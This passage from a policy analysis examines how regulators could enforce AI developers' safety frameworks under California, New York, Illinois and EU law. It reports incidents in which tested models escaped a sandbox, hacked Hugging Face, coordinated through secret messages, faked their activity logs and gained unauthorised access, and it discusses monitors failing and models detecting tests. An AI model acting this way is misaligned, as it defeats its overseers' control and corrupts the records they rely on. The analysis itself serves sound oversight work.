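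OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. In the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability. It did not argue in either the system card or its statement to Nolan that the Preparedness Framework was non-binding.

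The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's risk column, where OpenAI warned that a highly autonomous model able to bypass its technical restrictions could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. The safeguards column does not make autonomy a condition. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy separately and proposed, as a potential response, a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category. If the cyber entry also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that proposal.

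OpenAI's best argument is that it selects safeguards by identifying how a harm could plausibly happen, and a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to cause the harm described in the risk column. OpenAI also headed the column of safeguards "guidelines", which fits Coggins and colleagues' conclusion that the document guarantees very little. However, the entry itself begins with "Require".

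The framework already covers the argument about autonomy, because it lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. OpenAI would make this claim in a Safeguards Report, an internal document reviewed by its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The document as a whole seems to make the most sense if low autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement and OpenAI has to provide evidence for it.

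The evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a test of command-line tasks. A spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

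The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, called the clause unambiguous and argued that OpenAI had breached it even under the company's own reading. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, and he thought it should have treated autonomy the same way. That would have been consistent, but OpenAI could answer that its framework set no High threshold for autonomy and did not require the company to assume the worst where it lacked a test.

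An enforcer would still have to establish some facts. The clause concerns internal use, so a breach would date from when OpenAI's staff began using the model on a large scale, which may have been before the public release. The clause does not define "large-scale." OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring covered nearly all internal use of its Codex models but took place only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the clause applied, that admission would be damaging, although OpenAI could still try to show that other safeguards met the standard.

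The clause came up again in July, after the Hugging Face hack. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards.

### The dispute over missing risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework set out tiers from one to three for how dangerous a model's capabilities are. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without publishing their tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The models were GPT-5.6 preview (released in June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September).

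OpenAI again said it was "confident" of its compliance. It had published evaluations of the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI did not say in its reply why the tiers were missing.

Any promise by OpenAI to publish a tier for every model has to be inferred from two passages read together, because OpenAI never stated it explicitly. In one, OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". In the other, it says it documents the results of its risk assessments in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. The Midas Project's best argument is that a tier is the result of an assessment, so a report without a tier omits the result. OpenAI's best argument is that the tiers are a tool for reaching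 a decision, that it kept the discretion not to use them, and that it promised to publish only "details" of its assessments in system cards.

The complaint is stronger for some categories of risk than for others. Forlini says the framework commits OpenAI to assigning a tier in each of four categories, but OpenAI set out no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to assign.

For cyber offence and for chemical and biological weapons, the missing tier may be mostly a labelling problem, because OpenAI defined Tiers 2 and 3 in nearly the same words as "High" and "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, which anyone comparing the two frameworks could match to Tier 3.

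The complaint is strongest on loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess this category, so readers cannot translate a rating from it. In the newer framework, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. It calls most of the tiers for these risks "exploratory", which might explain a tentative rating better than a missing one. OpenAI could reply that the alignment evaluations in Astra's system card are the "details" it promised. OpenAI (2026) amended that card on 22 and 29 September, after the complaint, but the change-log entries for those dates concern alignment evaluations and a new agent product, not risk tiers.

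Public documents cannot show whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally. If it did, the dispute is only about publication, but if it did not, it may have skipped part of the assessment it described, which would be more serious. An enforcer should therefore ask for the internal estimates before arguing about what OpenAI had to publish. The enforcer can also rely on SB 53's requirement to summarize risk assessment results, which applies regardless of what OpenAI wrote about tiers.

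### Whose reading should govern

No authority had publicly ruled on either complaint by early December 2026. Nolan reported that the California Attorney General's office declined in February to confirm or deny any investigation. The office's own suit against OpenAI is only weeks old. It is therefore still uncertain how a court would read an unclear commitment in a safety framework.

If a developer's explanation after the event were enough to settle what a commitment meant, the company could escape almost any commitment by announcing that it had meant something narrower. OpenAI published its "intended meaning" in the same document that announced the release, and wrote that it had only "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. The case for accepting such explanations is that frameworks are technical documents and the company knows best what it was trying to prevent.

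An explanation deserves more weight if records from before the dispute support it. Drafts of the clause, advice to staff and earlier decisions by the Safety Advisory Group could show that people at OpenAI had always understood autonomy to be a condition. They could also show that staff were preparing the safeguards until someone noticed the safeguards would not be ready.

The alternative is to give the words their ordinary meaning, as an informed reader would have understood them when the company acted. This suits a law based on publication, because the public and the regulator can rely only on what the company published. Interpretations written before a dispute are useful evidence of that meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from before the GPT-5.3-Codex release, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a consequence of High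 cyber capability and did not mention autonomy in that entry. It added "probably", so there was some doubt about the meaning even then.

Ordinary meaning does not require an absurdly literal reading. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework advertises "27/7/365" incident response, which readers would understand as 24/7/365. Context can also narrow a sentence's meaning, which is why the risk column matters in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. On balance, though, the framework as a whole supports the Midas Project's view that the High cyber rating was enough to trigger the requirement.

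If a clause is still unclear, a court could borrow a rule from contract law and interpret it against whoever drafted it. The usual justification for this rule applies strongly to safety frameworks, because the developer wrote the document alone and could have made it clearer with little effort. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before releasing the model. The main objection is that SB 53 imposes penalties, and courts are reluctant to penalize someone who had no fair warning of what the law required. That objection is weaker than usual because the company wrote the requirement itself.

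A more practical worry is that enforcement could weaken future frameworks. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had broken the law, but noted that enforcement would punish it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A rule that reads ambiguity against the drafter would not affect a sentence such as "we may solicit input", which is clear but commits the company to nothing. If applied harshly, the rule could push companies to replace imperfect promises with sentences like that.

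The rule therefore works best as a last resort, when the words, the context and earlier records leave two readings about equally plausible. A court could still reduce the penalty for a reasonable misreading. An enforcer can prevent some of these disputes by sending each developer a list of its unclear commitments and asking how it interprets them. The best time to ask is before the next model is ready, when the developer does not yet know which answer will suit it.

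## What regulators receive and what they can compel

For many commitments in a safety framework, the evidence of whether the developer complied stays inside the company. Under the three state laws, developers send the authorities short summaries and, occasionally, incident reports. A state that wants the underlying test results, logs or minutes has to demand them, and its power to do so comes mostly from older laws.

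### What arrives without a request

The transparency report is usually the most detailed document a regulator sees, and it is the same version the developer publishes for everyone. Staff of a California State Assembly committee noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company can therefore summarize a risk assessment in one paragraph or in 50 pages. Illinois will also require the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can more easily verify claims about models.

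Large frontier developers send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use only to the state. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer can set itself in California but must agree with the agency in New York and Illinois. These summaries could be valuable because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. But the duty covers "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that assessed nothing would have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this kind of rule rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. The framework duty limits the problem because a developer must describe how it assesses internal use and then do what it described.

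An incident report is even shorter. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. Developers in California file it through a confidential portal, which the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

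In California, companies must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, they have 72 hours, and the deadline can start once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A company in California therefore has less reason to decide quickly whether something odd in its logs was an incident.

### Redaction, retention and secrecy

When a developer publishes a framework or transparency report, it may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as the need for secrecy allows, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The laws in all three states use nearly the same wording.

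This retention duty covers only what the developer cut from a published document, not the test logs, emails and minutes behind that document. A company could delete the raw results of an evaluation after six months without breaking this clause, although doing so might break a promise in its framework or a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit it expects.

None of the three laws requires a developer to show the state an unredacted copy on request. The Illinois General Assembly gave outside auditors access to unredacted materials, but entitled state officials only to a redacted version of the audit report. Yet its Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some of them by other means.

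All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records laws. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Secrecy may also make companies more candid with the state. But watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which relied on public documents for its complaints against OpenAI, cannot check what companies tell the authorities.

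In California, the internal-use summaries may not reach the people who bring cases. Cal OES must restrict them to personnel "with a specific need to know". SB 53 lets it forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The Attorney General could argue that his staff need to know. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the revised RAISE Act, avoids this problem by letting the state's new office share the summaries with other government bodies and requiring it to consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

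### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 show how little of this information a serious event might produce. The company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages.

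KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service. They gave themselves wider access rights and moved from computer to computer across OpenAI's research network until they found one that was online. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

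Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days later, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

In late August, the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation they had carried out with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working autonomously) had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

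### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. It had injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage, so it could qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developer, which has several conditions.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions from OpenAI. The faked logs are strong evidence that they had, but that finding came out after Snow testified.

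The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox. KQED described the law as expressly excluding this kind of evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena's view that the exception arguably did not apply fits the wording better.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the hack, which caused limited financial harm and no injuries, too remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. The counterargument is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and these models did both. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale, and one small hack is only indirect evidence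 of that.

Snow's conclusion was therefore reasonable on 10 August but is more debatable now. Cal OES later told Mission Local, correctly, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But the legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its reasons for passing the law, and this incident involved both.

The deeper problem is that the developer decides whether to report, often using evidence that nobody else has. Incident reports are meant to give the state a reason to investigate, but whether an incident falls in this category depends on facts that may emerge only from an investigation. Arnold and Llerena propose making model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. Cal OES would have to sort through more reports, but a report with four short items takes a company little effort to write.

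### What the required reports would have revealed

If neither company had said anything publicly, Cal OES would have expected no incident report, on its own reading of the law. OpenAI owed no transparency report for the unreleased model, and its report on GPT-5.6 had to summarize risk assessments but not every event during testing. OpenAI's next summary of internal-use risk might have mentioned the escape, but only if OpenAI had included it in an assessment, and that summary could have arrived up to three months later.

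Even a mandatory incident report would have left out most of what an enforcer needs. Arnold and Llerena list questions still unanswered in July, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. Public accounts differed even on how long the attack lasted. Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states described an intrusion of several days in a letter to OpenAI on 4 August.

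The outside investigation answered only some of these questions. It covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An enforcer would need that information to decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common such escapes are. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Other developers may have had none, or may not have disclosed them, since voluntary disclosure attracts scrutiny that silent competitors avoid. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying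 with SB 53".

OpenAI has proposed that the law require monitoring of models during training and evaluation to catch events such as break-ins (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of monitoring could also shield OpenAI from smaller competitors. Monitoring would make useful records more likely to exist, but the state would still need a way to obtain them.

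### Subpoenas

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General sue but gives him no power to demand records before suing. He can demand them under the state's Government Code, which lets the head of a state department subpoena documents and testimony during an investigation and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. He does not need evidence of a violation first. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. California's Supreme Court adopted the same approach in 1961.

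In practice, the state started with an event that was already public. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena came about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Bonta sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

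A state can use this tool without a frontier AI law. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the same incident, issued under the state's deceptive trade practices law. It ordered the company to appear with documents about the "July 2026 Intrusion". Requests without legal force have achieved less. Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reported that they had little success.

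The main weakness of a subpoena is that investigators must know what to ask for, including which records would prove that a safeguard worked. The company's lawyers then search the files, and they can dispute the scope of the request in court. An attorney general could reduce this problem by copying OSHA's refinery inspectors, who asked for a complete list and chose which items to examine. An AI developer could similarly be asked for an index of every evaluation, internal incident and release approval over a given period.

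### New York's and Illinois's agencies

The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois do not give subpoena or inspection powers to New York's new office or the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Both laws require large frontier developers to name contacts to receive government inquiries, but do not require those contacts to answer. The attorneys general of both states can issue subpoenas under older fraud and consumer protection laws, although those laws have their own conditions and do not cover every breach of a framework.

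New York's office can make rules, which may be an important advantage. The New York State Senate specifically allowed it to consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident, and requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to require a follow-up report with a timeline and an account of which safeguards failed. Covering an event like the Hugging Face hack would be harder, because the statute defines a critical safety incident and the hack may not qualify. The office might be able to create a separate duty to report serious security failures, since it can add requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency", but a developer could challenge such a rule as an attempt to rewrite the definition.

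### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators much more direct access. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

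If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model and can demand access to it through an application programming interface (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code.

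Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding, which could turn a vague promise in a company's framework into a specific obligation.

These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack. They apply more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the unreleased model, because the Act's duties concern models that a provider places on the EU market. Evaluating a model can show what it is able to do and how its current safeguards respond, but the Commission would have to rely on documents to establish whether the company ran a test it had promised.

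### Inspecting without suspicion

OSHA can inspect a workplace without first receiving a complaint or waiting for an accident. After presenting their credentials, its inspectors can enter at a reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and question workers in private. The US Supreme Court decided in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that an employer can refuse to let them in without a warrant. But OSHA can get a warrant without evidence of a violation at that site by showing that it selected the workplace under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria.

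| Authority | Records it can demand | Direct access | Must it suspect a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Safety records, by inspection or subpoena | Can enter the workplace and interview workers | No, if it follows a neutral plan |
| California Attorney General | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | None under SB 53 | No |
| Cal OES | None beyond the required reports | None under SB 53 | Not applicable |
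| New York's office | Further reports, if it makes rules requiring them | None under the RAISE Act | No |
| Illinois agency | Redacted audit reports | None under the Act | No |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Documents and information | Can evaluate the model | No, but an evaluation must meet the conditions in Article 92 |

The right to enter a building matters less for AI than for refineries, because walking through a data centre would reveal little about a company's safeguards. A useful equivalent would be the right to search logs and test records directly and to interview engineers without giving the company the questions in advance. California's Attorney General could come closest to this by combining a broad subpoena for records with testimony from staff. The law would let him do this routinely for every large frontier developer, but each demand could lead to a dispute, whereas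 refineries expect inspections as part of OSHA's ordinary work.

Any of these authorities would also need staff who can understand what they obtain. SB 53 sets no minimum number of staff or technical specialists for Cal OES or the Attorney General. Cal OES has hired at least one researcher in the field, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report with Ziosi while at Oxford. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should make it easier to pay for specialists, but SB 53 includes no such charge.

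## Testing whether safeguards operated as promised

Anthropic runs automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had been off for 11 months in its models' conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name. After noticing it, Anthropic took a less favourable view of the chemical and biological risk it had assessed in February.

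If an enforcer had asked only whether Anthropic had such filters, Anthropic could truthfully have said yes. To show that a safeguard worked, the enforcer needs evidence that it ran in every case the commitment covers, that it caught what it was meant to catch, and that someone acted on the result. Whether the lack of filters on contractors' conversations violated SB 53 depends on whether the framework Anthropic designated under the law promised to filter those conversations as well as customers'.

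### Evidence for each kind of commitment

The best evidence differs from one commitment to the next. The table covers six common kinds.

| Commitment | Record made at the time | Person to interview | Direct test | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Raw transcripts, settings, and the identifier of the model version | Engineer who ran the tests | Rerun a test on the stored model | The company tested a different version, or the model recognised the test |
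| Release decisions | Minutes, sign-offs, and the risk assessment as it then stood | Someone who objected or asked for more time | Compare the times of the last test, the approval and the first use | Someone signed after the release, or before the tests were finished |
| Security of model weights | Access logs and lists of permissions | Engineer who grants access | Try to copy the weights from an account without permission | The log omits some copies, or several people share an account |
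| Misuse filters | History of settings, and a filter result for each request | Engineer on call for the filters | Send harmless requests that should trigger the filter by every route to the model | Counts of blocked requests omit traffic the filter never saw |
| Monitoring of internal use | List of all AI agent runs, alerts and reviewers' decisions | Person who reviews alerts | Plant a suspicious run and see whether anyone responds | Few alerts may mean good behaviour, a weak monitor or unmonitored agents |
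| Incident response | First alert, messages between staff, and the incident ticket | Whoever first noticed the problem | Hold an unannounced drill | The ticket starts the clock long after the first warning |

Most of the direct tests need the company's cooperation, but California's Attorney General can subpoena the company's own results from similar tests.

For capability evaluations, the score is less useful than the rest of the record. Developers often keep training a model after the early tests, so the released version may differ from the one tested. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, as METR (2026) warned in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the score, the transcripts may reveal this problem if the model wrote that it suspected an evaluation.

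Some evaluations rely on staff opinion instead of tests. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low. It based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In the executive summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, an error that an enforcer could find in minutes if it had the 16 answers.

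METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, supported it. That agreement helps Anthropic show that its risk judgment was right, but it would not be a defense for a company accused of skipping an assessment. If a framework promises an assessment before release, a company that releases without one has broken its commitment, even if it guessed the risk correctly.

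The order of events matters most for release decisions. An enforcer should take the time of first use from server logs, because a company may give some customers access before the public announcement. For internal use, the relevant time is when staff could first use the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment, and an enforcer could check the timing of that review against the logs too.

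OpenAI has promised that access to model weights requires approval by several people. An inspector can test a promise like this by reviewing the approvals on file to see whether the paperwork is in order. To find out whether anyone accessed the weights without approval, the inspector can start from the access log and look for the approvals that match each entry, much as OSHA's inspectors did with production records. The inspector also needs a list of every place where the company stores the weights, because the log for one server will not record access to a copy on another.

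Monitoring of internal use is harder to check because it has several steps. Typically, a separate AI model reads transcripts of what the company's agents did and flags suspicious actions, and a person then judges whether they are a real concern. Any of these steps can fail while the others appear to work. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the failures Anthropic disclosed in August. Confirming that every alert was properly reviewed would not reveal agents like these, because nothing they did could raise an alert.

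Incident records can make a slow response look quick when the incident is discovered late. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth, which dated from January but was not found until August. A ticket opened in August could show a prompt response to a seven-month-old incident. The same outside partner had built all four tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so some of the relevant records may belong to that company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the first incidents partly to a failure of operational security and describes new practices for outside evaluators.

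### Why records made at the time count for more

A report written for a regulator can be honest and still leave out awkward facts, because its writer knows what it needs to show and usually has a lawyer check it. Test logs are less prone to this because the engineer running the test does not know which details will matter in a dispute a year later.

Anthropic's August risk report is a mild example. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly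 two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. The underlying measurements would be better evidence than either version.

Companies also revise their reports. METR reviewed the version of Anthropic's February report that it first received, then reviewed the company's planned changes. It published both reviews and advised readers to use the original review. An enforcer also has reason to insist on the first version of a report, because a corrected one does not show what information executives had when they approved a model.

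Interviews and written answers are still necessary, since logs rarely record why someone made a decision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used existing internal materials, written answers and interviews. Existing materials are the hardest to shape after the event. Written answers are the easiest, because several people can edit them before anyone outside sees them. Interviews fall in between, and work best when the interviewer already has the logs and can ask about a specific gap.

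Logs can be wrong too. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the attack on Hugging Face, so records of an agent's conduct are more reliable if they are stored on a system the agent cannot write to. Comparing them with records the company keeps for unrelated reasons also helps. For example, a two-day evaluation uses a lot of computing time, so it should appear in the billing or scheduling records as well as in the safety team's files.

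A missing log is ambiguous because the company may have had no duty to keep it. Its absence is more suspicious if the system normally creates the log automatically, or if logs exist for every model except the one in dispute.

### How many cases to check

Suppose a company promises that a person will review every alert from its internal monitoring system, and the system produced 10,000 alerts last quarter. An inspector cannot read them all but can pick a random sample and check whether a person reviewed each one.

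Let *p* be the share of alerts that nobody reviewed. The chance that a randomly chosen alert was properly reviewed is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* alerts in a sample were properly reviewed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For this to be at least 95 percent, (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

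*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the company skipped the review in 5 percent of cases, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the inspector needs 59 alerts. If it skipped 1 percent, the answer is 298.1, so the inspector needs 299. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same results and is easier to remember.

| Share of cases in which the company skipped the step | Cases needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a failure | Chance that 59 cases include a failure |
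|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 99.8 percent |
| 5 percent | 59 | 95 percent |
| 2 percent | 149 | 70 percent |
| 1 percent | 299 | 45 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 6 percent |

A clean sample of 59 is good evidence that the company skipped the step in fewer than 5 percent of cases, but not that it never skipped the step. If the company skipped it in 1 percent of cases, an inspector would miss the problem more often than not.

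The formula assumes that the inspector draws from a complete list, which is the easiest assumption to get wrong. No sample of customers' conversations, however large, would have revealed that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors. Anthropic also first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which Anthropic came across only while collecting files for METR. An inspector should therefore build the list from a source that the safety team does not control, such as the records of every job that ran on the company's computers.

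The inspector must also choose the sample, and do so at random. The inspector should copy the log before the company learns which alerts are in the sample, because the company could otherwise complete the missing reviews before handing over the records. Choosing whole teams or weeks instead of single alerts weakens the result when failures cluster. If all the failures are in one team out of 20, an inspector who picks three teams has only a 15 percent chance of including that team.

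Another assumption is that the inspector will recognise every failure in the sample. But an alert marked "reviewed" may have received only two seconds of attention. If the inspector spots only half the failures, a 5 percent failure rate looks like 2.5 percent, and the necessary sample size rises from 59 to 119.

The formula treats each draw as independent, which is close to true for a long list. On a short list the inspector needs fewer cases, because each case that passes raises the share of failures among those left. With 10 failures among 200 alerts, checking 51 is enough. Major model releases may number only a handful a year, so the inspector should check all of them rather than a sample.

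Sampling is also unsuitable for detecting a failure that is very rare and very serious, such as a single theft of model weights. Software can sometimes search all the records instead. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

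That is much more thorough than a sample, but it depends on how well both stages work. Finding four known incidents is a small test of the method. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of finding all four. An enforcer could ask for a stricter test in which a few dozen invented incidents are hidden among the transcripts. It would also be sensible to have people or another company's model check part of the work, since Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models.

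### What outside reviewers have found

METR has published the most detailed outside reviews of a developer's safety claims. These reviews mainly assess whether the developer's models pose a catastrophic risk, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether it followed its safety framework. But they show how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examined the section of the August report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It also claimed that monitoring, isolated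 computing environments and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could read Anthropic's description of its monitoring but did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not alter any conclusion.

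The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

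An enforcer should therefore not treat a finding of low risk as evidence that the safeguards worked. A model that is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe won't cause one even if the monitoring fails. The finding also becomes outdated as models improve. The comment on monitoring is more useful to an enforcer, although it was based on reading examples, which could not establish how often the monitoring failed.

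The terms of access have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR used extensive non-public data for two documents it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Many frameworks attach duties to thresholds, so whether a model has crossed one can determine whether those duties applied.

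Despite this greater access, the public could not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An attorney general could use that table to draft a subpoena, since it identifies existing records that an expert considered important. But the records might not settle much. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

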